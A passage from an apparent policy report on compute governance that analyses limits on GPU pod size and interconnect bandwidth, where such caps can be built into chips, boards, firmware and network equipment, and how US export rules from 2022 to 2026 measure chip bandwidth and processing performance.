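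The next table shows how the 90-day result changes with the number of chips and their generation. It assumes 40% utilization and peak 16-bit speeds of 0.312 PFLOP/s for an A100, 0.989 for an H100 and 2.25 for a GB200 GPU.

| Chips in the set | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² |
| 72 | 7.0 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 144 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
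| 1,152 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ |

From the A100 to the GB200, the total compute of a given number of chips rose sevenfold. Training at 8-bit precision can double it again on the two newer chips. A set already in use cannot benefit from newer chips because its members are permanent, but a rule that simply allows sets of 72 chips would let each new generation of sets train larger models.

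The sets may also grow. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit for electrical scale-up networks at a single rack of about 72 to 144 GPUs, because the links must leave the chip along its edge, where memory connections already take up much of the space. Optical links could raise the limit above 1,152 GPUs. The study proposes these large pods for inference, but a set of 1,152 GB200 GPUs could also pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 112 days. The EU AI Act imposes additional safety duties on developers above that amount.

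A rule could limit computing power and memory instead of the number of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. One example it gives is the 72-GPU GB200 rack, which has about ten times the computing power of 16 H100s. According to Rahman, the treaty would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP upward, so the rack's total computation over 90 days falls in the monitored range.

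Memory needs its own limit because it does not increase in proportion to speed. One of Rahman's scenarios uses groups of 50 A100s, which together are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4 TB of memory instead of 1.28 TB. The extra memory helps someone who secretly links many small groups, because each group can hold a larger model. In a truly isolated group, the same slow chips would serve a regulator's purpose quite well. They could run Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter but could complete only about 5 × 10²² training operations in 90 days.

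### How experts rate the designs

Feasibility ratings depend mostly on where the limit is built in. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a fixed set built into the chips as medium and expect it to take three to five years, partly because it means replacing hardware. They rate limits in the networking equipment around a pod as high and estimate one to two years. Ansari likewise calls external limits on cluster size "near-term" but chip-level restrictions "speculative", the lowest of four grades, for concepts without a clear path to implementation.

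*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a seemingly more optimistic estimate of less than a year of research for fixed sets. It takes this figure from Scher and Thiergart, who gave it for bandwidth limits between servers. The figure therefore applies to a boundary cap in the data center, not to chips that recognize one another. For controls inside the chip, the same paper estimates that development will take several years.

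Ansari's lowest grade may be too severe, because it comes from a literature review that uses the more cautious assessment whenever sources disagree, and the H100 already has several of the required parts. But nobody has shown that these parts can enforce a membership list against the chip's owner. The study by O'Gara and colleagues came out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. It contains no finished design and leaves open questions including the right size for a pod and whether limits in networking equipment would disrupt work other than AI training.

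Even a successful design would take time to have an effect. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues note that manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips without such mechanisms.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also doubts that fixed sets will be useful for long, because low-communication training needs much less bandwidth between pods. It recommends using fixed sets only with mechanisms that track or limit total computation. Ansari repeats this doubt by quoting the earlier paper, so the two opinions are not independent.

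Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training without affecting legitimate high-performance computing. This slightly overstates the gap for language models, because Scher and Thiergart had already calculated an illustrative cap. But their calculation covers only the bandwidth a language model needs to serve users, and a climate simulation spread over several pods could need far more.

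The effect of the original proposal's 1 GB/s limit depends on whether it applies to a whole pod or to each chip. If it applies to a 72-chip pod, one exchange of DeepSeek-R1's 1.342 TB gradient takes 22 minutes, and a ten-second training step becomes about 135 times as long. The pod's text fits easily within the limit, even at 250 bytes per token. However, a violator who reduced gradient traffic 10,000-fold, as Scher and Thiergart assume, would need only 13 MB/s, so the limit would not slow that run. If the limit applies to each chip, the 72 chips can together send 72 GB/s. The full gradient then crosses in 19 seconds, so even ordinary training would take at most about three times as long.

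## Engineering options for placing a permanent cap in a server

A permanent cap does not need keys or chip identities. The manufacturer leaves out, disables or slows some of the links before selling a server, and the limit applies whatever device is at the other end. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* distinguishes limits built into the chip from limits that the facility imposes. A cap could also go somewhere between the two, such as on the server's circuit boards or network cards. Its location determines which traffic it covers and what an owner would need to undo it.

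### The routes between two GPUs

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the parts that data passes through in NVIDIA's current rack, which has two main routes from one GPU to another.

The NVLink route begins in a chiplet at one end of the GPU's package. This small die, separate from the large compute dies, holds the circuits that turn data into electrical signals. From the chiplet, 36 links cross the circuit board and the rack's copper backplane to 36 switch chips, one link to each. The switches pass the data to the receiving GPU.

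The host route begins at another chiplet, which connects the GPU to its host processor, Vera, at up to 1.8 TB/s. Vera starts programs on the GPUs and supplies them with data. It sends outgoing data over PCIe to a ConnectX-9 network card, and the scale-out switches carry it to another rack. Each GPU has two of these cards, with a combined bandwidth of 0.4 TB/s, counting both directions. Every four GPUs also share a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with a full processor of its own. It connects them to users and storage and adds 0.05 TB/s per GPU.

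The path between the GPU and the network card has changed with each generation. In the GB200 rack, data went through the host processor. In the GB300 rack, the GPU connected directly to the card, and in Vera Rubin the data goes through the host processor again. A cap in the host processor would have missed this traffic in the GB300.

The table lists the possible places for a cap, roughly in the order in which data reaches them.

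| Place for the cap | Traffic it covers | What it leaves open | Cost to the maker | What reversal would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link circuits left out of the die | The missing links | The host route | A new die or chiplet | New silicon |
| Links disabled by fuses | The disabled links | Remaining links and the host route | Low, if the die has a fuse setting for each link | New silicon, if no firmware is involved |
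| Package or board wiring | Links that use this wiring | Every other connection of the die | A new package or board | Physical work for a board, usually a new chip for a package |
| Chip firmware | All ports of one chip | Nothing, if it limits every port | Development and updates | Only software |
| Driver and management software | Up to the whole cluster | Anything the owner runs without it | Low | Only software |
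| Scale-up switch | NVLink traffic through its ports | The host route | A new switch chip or new firmware | Physical work, or only software |
| Host processor and PCIe | One server's host traffic | NVLink and any direct link to a network card | Slower loading of models | Physical work, or only software |
| Network card or DPU | Traffic through that card | NVLink and other cards | Low, since many cards are programmable | Physical work, or only software |
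| Scale-out switch | Traffic through its ports | Everything inside the rack | None for the GPU maker | Physical work, or only software |

### Chips without fast links

Software cannot enable a link that the die does not have. NVIDIA already sells chips without such a link for commercial reasons. Its RTX 4090, a gaming GPU from 2022, lacks NVLink, which the top model of the previous generation had. Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang said the company wanted the space for AI processing. The card maker Gigabyte left a place for NVLink contacts on its circuit board, but it had no copper, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink*. Contacts would not have worked anyway, because the die doesn't support the link.

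Gaming GPUs have been used for AI training despite their weak interconnects. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of them and connected them for training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. The customers' reasons could include lower prices and avoiding export-controlled products.

The Rubin CPX, which NVIDIA announced in September 2025 for the prefill phase of inference, is a closer match to what proponents of link limits want. In *Another Giant Leap*, Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) put its 4-bit speed at 60% of a regular Rubin GPU's. It has no NVLink circuits and reaches other GPUs through PCIe and ConnectX-9 cards, which Patel and colleagues consider sufficient for pipeline parallelism. Their analysis also shows that leaving out links can save money, because the chip needs no separate chiplets for its connections and, with cheaper memory as well, no advanced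 packaging.

Even so, one ConnectX-9 card carries 100 GB/s in each direction, a hundred thousand times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for an entire pod. A chip without NVLink therefore has a moderate per-chip cap and no boundary cap. The CPX is also an uncertain precedent because NVIDIA has changed its plans. By February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected the CPX to appear only in racks of its own, and NVIDIA was exploring versions with the more expensive memory.

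A manufacturer that leaves out the link circuits has to design and produce a second die if it still wants to sell the full-speed chip elsewhere. This might be cheaper with Rubin, whose NVLink circuits are in their own chiplet, because NVIDIA could in principle combine the same compute dies with a slower chiplet.

### Fuses and product tiers

Manufacturers usually make one die for several products and disable parts of it, partly because large chips often have a few faulty units. They test which units work and sort the chips into products accordingly, a practice known as binning. NVIDIA prints 91 cores on each Vera processor but sells it with 88, so it can still sell a chip with three faulty cores.

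The manufacturer records its choice by blowing tiny fuses on the die. In the electric fuse that Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002) presented, a current moves atoms along a thin conducting strip until its resistance changes permanently. The chip's circuits read the result as a 0 or a 1. Older fuses had to be blown with a laser, which could not reach them once the die was packaged. Electric fuses can be blown after packaging, and *Product specific sub-micron E-fuse reliability and design qualification* (2003) explains that manufacturers can use them to repair packaged dies and so discard fewer. A manufacturer capping link speed could therefore wait until after packaging to decide which chips to slow down for which market.

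The H100 has 18 NVLink links of 50 GB/s each, counting both directions. Disabling ten of them would leave 400 GB/s, which is also the total NVLink bandwidth of the H800, NVIDIA's reduced version for China. Doing this with fuses requires a separate setting for each link or small group of links, which takes design effort. SemiAccurate, relying on unnamed sources, reported that an older NVIDIA chip, the GK104, would come in a full version with eight groups of processing units and a partly disabled version with seven. In the generation before the GK104, NVIDIA could disable units only in much larger blocks.

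Disabling whole links also limits how low a cap can be set. On an H100, the lowest cap above zero would be 50 GB/s, which suits a per-chip cap but is far too high for the boundary caps calculated for treaties. A cap of 1 MB/s needs a circuit that slows or meters the data. Disabling links also provides no way to distinguish a neighbor in the same pod from a chip in another building.

A fuse only stores a value, and some other part of the chip has to act on it. If fixed logic cuts off the link, no software can interfere. If firmware reads the fuse and then sets the speed, the cap is only as secure as the firmware. Chips of either kind would have the same data sheet, so a regulator that relies on fuses would need to examine the chip's design.

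NVIDIA's RTX 50 gaming cards show how permanent a mistake at this level can be. In early 2025, buyers found that some cards had 168 render output units, which finish the pixels of an image, instead of 176. NVIDIA blamed a manufacturing anomaly that affected less than 0.5% of the GPUs. It estimated the performance loss at 4%, although one affected card was around 14% slower in a benchmark. According to heise online's *Nvidia's RTX-5000 partly sold with fewer ROPs than specified*, it is likely that the missing units were faulty and that NVIDIA had deactivated them. Software usually cannot turn such units back on. Before the cause was known, TechPowerUp (2025) hoped for a software bug that an update could fix, because the only remedy for fused-off units would be a replacement or refund.

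The affected card that TechPowerUp examined had passed quality tests at both NVIDIA and the card's maker, Zotac. Factory tests might also miss the opposite error, an export chip left with too many working links. Regulators would need to measure the links on at least a sample of finished chips.

### Boards, firmware and drivers

Board design already determines part of a GPU's bandwidth. In the Vera Rubin rack, each GPU has two 800 Gb/s ConnectX-9 cards. NVIDIA also sells Rubin GPUs in servers of eight, where each GPU has one card and therefore half the bandwidth to other servers. A manufacturer could cap bandwidth the same way without changing the chip. But all the circuits in the die would still work, and an owner could use them with a different board. Wiring inside the package is better protected, since changing it would mean taking apart and rebuilding the most delicate part of the product.

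Firmware can enforce rules that fuses cannot, such as a limit on total traffic per day. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small programmable processors. These processors can directly access the chip's state, and they are harder to tamper with than a separate component because they are on the main die. Ansari writes that the H100 already counts the data it moves over NVLink and PCIe. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for controls against a hostile owner.

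Each chip's firmware has information only about its own ports, while management software covers far more. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA programs that together show an operator most of what happens in a cluster. NCCL organizes communication among GPUs, UFM covers the network, and DCGM covers the GPUs themselves. These programs could be the easiest solution for an operator who wants to prove compliance. But they run on computers the operator controls, so an operator who doesn't want to comply could tamper with them. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could require such software without creating cheap opportunities for tampering.

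### Why owners can replace switches and network cards

Replacing a capped die means obtaining another advanced GPU, which an export rule is meant to prevent. Switches and network cards are separate products that data centers must be able to replace when they fail, and most are available from more than one supplier.

Large customers already choose their own networking hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions that Amazon puts another manufacturer's network cards into its NVIDIA racks. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace the BlueField-4 with their own module or a cheaper ConnectX-9. Operators can buy NVIDIA's InfiniBand or Ethernet switches for the scale-out network, or build it on Ethernet chips from Cisco and others.

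*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats the ability to replace a network card as an advantage, because a government can have a secure card installed without waiting for a new GPU. The card sits on the main path between servers and can encrypt data as it passes. It is also usually simpler than a host processor, so it offers fewer points of attack. Researchers have already built a bandwidth limiter on a DPU. These features make the card a good option for a data center that inspectors visit. After an export sale, however, there may be no inspections, so the cap lasts only as long as the owner leaves the card in place. A GPU that rejected unapproved cards would prevent the owner from removing the cap by swapping the card, but this again requires keys and chip identities.

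NVIDIA advertises that technicians can swap NVLink switch trays while the rack is running. But a customer can't buy a compatible switch from a competitor, and nacicankaya points out that nobody can modify such a proprietary chip without the vendor's participation. A cap in the switch would therefore depend on NVIDIA controlling who gets its uncapped switch trays. The cap would also have to apply to all 36 switch chips, because each carries only one thirty-sixth of a GPU's NVLink traffic.

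A cap on the connections between racks may require no new electronics. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the fast cables there, which carry about 400 GB/s, with copper connections of perhaps 100 MB/s. Sending DeepSeek-R1's gradient over one such connection would take 3.7 hours. The owner could reconnect fast cables just as easily, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes cable inspections and tamper-resistant enclosures for facilities limited this way.

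More elaborate equipment need not be expensive relative to the data center. nacicankaya estimates that devices that copy traffic for inspectors would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price if placed on its outside connections, and roughly 0.2% to 1.5% if placed on its internal optical links. These devices monitor traffic without limiting it, so the figures only roughly indicate the cost of a cap. Copper links inside the rack are harder to equip. A device inserted there has to regenerate the signal, which adds around 60 billionths of a second of delay at each step, and nacicankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture one.

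### Why a cap on one route is not enough

Software can send data over any route that connects two chips, so a cap on one link leaves the others available. If NVIDIA cut the NVLink speed of a Rubin GPU a hundredfold, from the advertised 3.6 TB/s to 0.036 TB/s, the network cards would still provide 0.45 TB/s. The GPU's total bandwidth would fall only about eightfold, from 4.05 to 0.486 TB/s. Two GPUs that share a Vera processor might retain even more bandwidth between them, because each has a much faster connection to the processor than to the network.

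The detour adds delay because data passes through more components, and it relies on a host processor that has other work to do. This would affect tensor parallelism most. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding more delay to PCIe to make the detour less attractive.

A manufacturer can slow the host route but cannot close it, because the GPU receives its programs, prompts and model parameters through it. Slowing it makes the operator wait longer whenever they load a model. PCIe can fill a Rubin GPU's 288 GB of memory in little more than two seconds, at 128 GB/s in one direction. At 1 GB/s, it would take almost five minutes, and at 1 MB/s more than three days. A very tight cap on this route therefore needs an exception for loading models, as does a cap at the edge of a pod.

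A boundary cap around the rack does not need to cover NVLink, which does not leave the rack, but it has to cover every network card. The 72 GPUs sit in 18 trays, each with eight ConnectX-9 cards and one BlueField-4. If the cap covered all the ConnectX-9 cards but not the BlueField-4s, the rack could still send 1.8 TB/s in each direction if the switches behind them were fast enough. That is more than 13 times the 134 GB/s that DeepSeek-R1's gradients require. Exchanging gradients between two racks would take 0.75 seconds of a ten-second training step, so the cap would barely slow training.

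Storage networks can create a similar gap. nacicankaya notes that some data centers keep the storage network separate from the ordinary Ethernet network, while others connect the two through shared switches. An inspector therefore can't assume that cables with different official purposes lead to separate networks. A device also misses traffic that stays below its own level of the network. For example, a limiter on the connections between racks doesn't affect the links within each rack.

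### Caps in silicon and caps in firmware

For exported chips that nobody will inspect, a cap in silicon is better than one in firmware. An attacker has to defeat a physical limit on each chip separately, whereas one firmware flaw can affect every chip that runs that firmware. The manufacturer can fix the flaw with an update but can't force a hostile owner to install it.

Firmware is clearly better for correcting errors. If a cap slows ordinary inference more than expected, an update can raise it on chips already in use. With fused links, the manufacturer has to replace the chips, as happened with the RTX 50 cards, and every chip sold before anyone notices the problem adds to the cost.

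Changes in the law cause the same difficulty. The United States introduced its test for advanced AI chips in October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it a year later. A manufacturer that had fused its chips to pass the old test could not restore their links, even if the new test no longer required slow links. If the new test was stricter, the manufacturer could blow more fuses in unsold chips but not in those already abroad.

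Manufacturers also want to sell one die in as many markets as possible. They cannot do this if they omit the link circuits, unless every customer can do without them. With fuses, a manufacturer can wait to set the cap until it knows where demand is highest, and send unsold stock there. With firmware, it can change the cap even after the sale. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which a license determines which processor features the customer can use. A link cap could work the same way, but the function that unlocks faster links for paying customers would also be an obvious target for attackers.

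A manufacturer could combine the two by fusing a maximum link speed and using firmware to set a lower one. NVIDIA does something comparable with power. Its Rubin GPUs come with standard settings of 1,800 and 2,300 watts on identical hardware, and customers can choose any value up to 2,300 watts in software. For links, the regulator would control the setting instead of the customer, and a successful attack on the firmware would raise the speed only to the fused maximum. The regulator would still have to choose that maximum before the sale, since no update can raise it later. A higher maximum would leave more room for later models but offer less protection once the firmware fails.

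## How export rules measure bandwidth and define a chip

The link speed that a manufacturer fuses into an export chip depends on how the law adds up the bandwidth of the chip's links. US export rules have counted bandwidth in several ways since October 2022. Their texts show which quantities an agency can define clearly enough for an exporter to calculate and a laboratory to check. Nearly all the thresholds apply to single chips, so those that cover links act as per-chip caps. Defining a single chip has become harder as manufacturers put several dies into one package.

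### The October 2022 test

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if both its links and its arithmetic were fast. BIS set the link threshold at 600 GB/s for the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", excluding connections to volatile memory. The arithmetic threshold was 4,800, which exporters checked by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. A chip reached it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Kendler (2022), then the official in charge of export administration, described the targets in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* as very high-performance chips that can also send information to other chips very rapidly.

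The H100, for example, has 18 NVLink links of 50 GB/s each, for 900 GB/s. Its PCIe connection adds 128 GB/s, bringing the total to 1,028 GB/s, counting both directions. The chip's connection to its own memory is more than three times as fast but does not count. A manufacturer that left PCIe unchanged could stay below 600 GB/s with at most nine NVLink links, which would bring the total to 578 GB/s. If the rule had counted only NVLink, eleven links would have passed.

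The threshold also covered chips that are "programmable to have" such a rate. A chip whose firmware held its links below 600 GB/s would still have needed a license if new firmware could raise them to that rate. Links that a fuse had permanently disabled would not have counted if no software could restore them. This wording favors more durable caps, but it does not define how hard a modification must be before a chip stops being "programmable".

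BIS took the transfer rate to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so exporters did not have to measure anything. That makes the test easy to apply, but a regulator needs another way to check whether a chip really has the advertised links.

The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with links at 599 GB/s was exempt from it at any computing speed. A lower BIS tier covered chips that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. That tier had little effect on sales to China, since it mainly required licenses for countries such as Iran and North Korea.

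### Why link speed left the test in 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link condition. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. In the new rule itself, BIS wrote more specifically that it had learned some chips outside the old test "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that link speed was the parameter NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around.

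This judgment counts against a per-chip cap near 600 GB/s, but not against a much tighter boundary cap. BIS based it on reporting, comments and intelligence, not on published training tests.

A commenter had asked BIS to explain how to calculate the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. BIS left the question unanswered in the rule. It replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry for advanced chips, but the revised entry does not contain it. The parameter remained only in the lower tier, at 150 GB/s, and the new notes for that tier no longer mention the manufacturer's brochure.

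BIS put more work into defining computing speed. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation". According to WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, an industry advisory committee helped the agency write a more precise formula for total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of two because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. The 2022 rule also considered the length of the result, which made a difference for the many chips that multiply 8-bit numbers but add up the products in a longer format. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them, excluding speedups from skipping zeros. NVIDIA's H200,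 with 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, has a TPP of 15,832.

The other new quantity, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. For chips made for data centers, the two quantities produced these tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
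| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may demand a license |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may demand a license |

BIS introduced density to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such combinations "chiplet workarounds". The H200's die measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. If NVIDIA cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold, but the density would still be 19.4 and each would need a license. If NVIDIA cut it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside every tier. The 2023 test would then not limit how fast the ten could exchange data.

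The density limit also favors large, slow chips. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 falls outside the lower tiers once its density drops below 1.6, which takes a little under 3,000 mm² of silicon, or about four dies the size of the H200's. BIS counts only dies with non-planar transistors, the type used in advanced manufacturing, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

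Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Kendler expected manufacturers to know whether they had designed or marketed a chip for that use. This part of the test therefore depends on the seller's documents, since a laboratory can't measure how a company markets a product.

### Bandwidth returns in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the US government again used bandwidth to restrict chip exports, this time in a notice to a single company. NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a license to sell China its H20 or any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The license requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to Fortune (2025), and NVIDIA announced a charge of $5.5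 billion.

The notice is a much weaker definition than the 2023 formulas. Its threshold is the performance of a specific product, the H20, so another manufacturer has to look up that chip's specifications, about 4 TB/s for memory and 0.9 TB/s for NVLink. Taken literally, the notice covers any chip that reaches either figure. It is then unclear what "combination" adds, unless a chip that falls short on both could still be covered under some unstated formula. The notice is useful to a regulator who wants to stop a particular sale quickly, but it offers little guidance to a designer planning a chip two years ahead.

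In an August 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a general test based on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. He wrote that BIS already used all four, although no general test for advanced AI chips had included interconnect speed since 2023. The thresholds would change with an annual assessment by US intelligence agencies of the best chip that China could produce in commercially relevant numbers, and American companies could sell chips that were at most marginally better. The letter contains no figures for link speed. Moolenaar also proposed limiting China's total computing power, domestic and imported, to 10% of that of the United States, because many chips that each pass a test can still be powerful "when networked at scale".

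The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose two of those quantities for its next rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026. To qualify for case-by-case license review instead of a presumption of denial, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (DRAM is the type of memory that most accelerators use). A qualifying chip still needs a license, and the rule applies only to exports from the United States to China or Macau.

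The thresholds closely fit two products that the rule names as examples. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and 6 TB/s. A tariff announced the same week fits them even more closely. According to JD Supra, one band covers TPPs from 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and another covers TPPs above 20,800 and below 21,100. The MI325X would just miss the second band at the rounded figure of 20,800, but AMD's more exact speed of 1,307.4 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 20,918, which is inside it.

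The 2026 rule defines interconnect bandwidth but sets no limit on it. The bandwidth is the total in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including the "system peripheral bus", which would cover PCIe. It excludes connections to other integrated circuits in the same package. The exporter must report the figure and explain any specification that has changed since the product's launch. An independent American laboratory must then test a sample of chips from each batch to confirm that this and the other reported figures are no higher than stated. This answers the question that BIS left open in 2023 and replaces reliance on published specifications with measurement.

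The definition would work for a limit on links between chips, but the memory threshold works against the aim of allowing inference, because decoding depends on fast memory. A chip with Rubin's 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth but no links to other accelerators would fail the 2026 test, though it would easily have passed the 2022 one. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the new policy on different grounds, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

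The most recent rule depends on how much computing power a customer receives, wherever the chips are. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), advanced chips have needed a license since November 19 if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had already written in 2023 that it was concerned about Chinese companies renting chips they could not import.

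### Two dies in one package

Totaling bandwidth over "all inputs and outputs" requires deciding where the chip ends. This is easy for an H100, whose logic is on a single die. Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, which includes the GPUs in the GB200 rack, joins two dies with a link of about 10 TB/s. Software treats the two dies as one GPU, but NVIDIA calls the connection a chip-to-chip link in its product description.

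If each die is a chip, this link's bandwidth alone is almost 17 times the 2022 threshold, and the accelerator would need a license even if the manufacturer removed all its other connections. If the package is the chip, the link is internal and doesn't count. A manufacturer could then limit the outside links to 578 GB/s, as in the H100 example, and pass the bandwidth test while the two dies still exchanged data at 10 TB/s. Two separate single-die chips under the same limit could exchange less than 600 GB/s.

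Counting each die as a separate chip makes the rules stricter about links, but it makes the 2026 test more lenient about computing power. A Blackwell GPU performs 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, and its memory bandwidth is about 8,000 GB/s. Both figures are over the limits for case-by-case review. Each die on its own has a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, and would qualify.

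The texts mostly support treating the package as the chip. TPP adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, and the 2023 definition of density adds up the area of the circuit's logic "dies", in the plural. BIS also refers to a general list of integrated circuits for examples, and that list includes multichip circuits, in which several dies share a common base. But the 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth mentions "other ICs on the same package", which implies that a die can be an integrated circuit of its own. BIS would probably not accept half a Blackwell as a chip for calculating TPP, since it named the weaker H200 as its example. A rule that limited link speed would still be safer if it stated that every quantity is measured per package.

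A regulator also can't use the type of link to tell whether a connection is internal or external, because the same technology can be used for both. AMD's MI300X has eight accelerator dies on top of four dies that handle memory and communication. TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging* explains that AMD uses its Infinity Fabric links both between the dies inside a package and between packages.

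If a rule counts only bandwidth that crosses the package boundary, a manufacturer close to the limit would have a reason to move more parts into the package. The MI300A combines six accelerator dies with three dies of ordinary processor cores, so traffic between the host processor and the accelerator stays inside the package and would not count. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, the host processor has its own package, so its connection to the accelerator, of up to 1.8 TB/s, would count in full. Two designs that do the same work would have very different totals.

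Since December 2024, American export controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM in most accelerators, as a separate product. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that this is possible because factories make the memory separately and join it to the GPU only during packaging. The link between two dies can't be controlled separately in this way because it doesn't exist until the dies are packaged together.

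### A chip the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of dies, but the American company Cerebras leaves almost the whole wafer in one piece. Its WSE-3 chip measures 46,225 mm², about 57 times the area of an H100, and contains 900,000 small cores. Cerebras puts the bandwidth of the network between the cores at 214 petabits per second, or nearly 27,000 TB/s. The system's external connections carry 1.2 terabits per second, which is 150 GB/s in each direction or 300 GB/s in total.

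By the 2022 counting method, this processor's total link bandwidth is half the 600 GB/s threshold, so it would not have needed a license under that test, however fast its arithmetic. Counting die by die gives the same result, because the wafer is one die. The processor does work that would otherwise take a group of ordinary accelerators, and the traffic that would pass between them over counted links stays inside the chip, where it isn't counted.

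The TPP limit covers Cerebras's WSE-3, a wafer-sized chip that the bandwidth test misses. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second. That peak may count the speedup from skipping zeros, which TPP excludes, but even a tenth of it at 16 bits would give a TPP of 200,000, nearly ten times the 2026 limit. The limit on memory bandwidth would not cover the WSE-3, because it applies only to DRAM and the chip keeps data in 44 GB of a different, faster type of memory spread among its cores.

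Any limit on external links therefore also needs a limit on what a single chip may contain, because otherwise the cheapest response to a link cap might be to build larger chips. BIS's formulas for processing speed can provide that limit.

### Boundaries beyond the package

A rule could also place the boundary at a circuit board, a rack, or a memory pool, which is all the processors that can directly read and write one another's memory. The next table applies each boundary to a simplified version of the Blackwell accelerator, with 10 TB/s between its two dies, 1.8 TB/s of NVLink and 0.1 TB/s to the scale-out network. The table counts bandwidth in both directions and leaves out the host processor. The board holds eight accelerators and their NVLink switches, and the rack holds 72 accelerators.

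| Boundary | Links that count | Traffic across the boundary | Designs it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Everything that leaves one die | 10.95 TB/s per die | The largest possible die, up to a wafer |
| Package | NVLink and network | 1.9 TB/s per package | More dies per package |
| Board | Network only | 0.8 TB/s per board | More accelerators per board, with switches on it |
| Rack | Network only | 7.2 TB/s per rack | Larger and denser racks |
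| Memory pool | Links that leave the pool | 7.2 TB/s if the pool is one rack | Fast links that span several racks |

The bandwidth crossing a board's edge can depend more on where the switches are than on how many accelerators the board holds. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the NVLink switches are in separate trays, so all NVLink traffic leaves the boards that hold the GPUs. A board of this kind with four accelerators would have 7.6 TB/s crossing its edge, compared with 0.8 TB/s for a board with eight accelerators and its own switches.

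The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on where the rule draws the boundary. The rack in the table has twelve times the 600 GB/s threshold, but each accelerator's share is only 100 GB/s. A rule for racks would have to divide total bandwidth by the number of accelerators or by their computing power.

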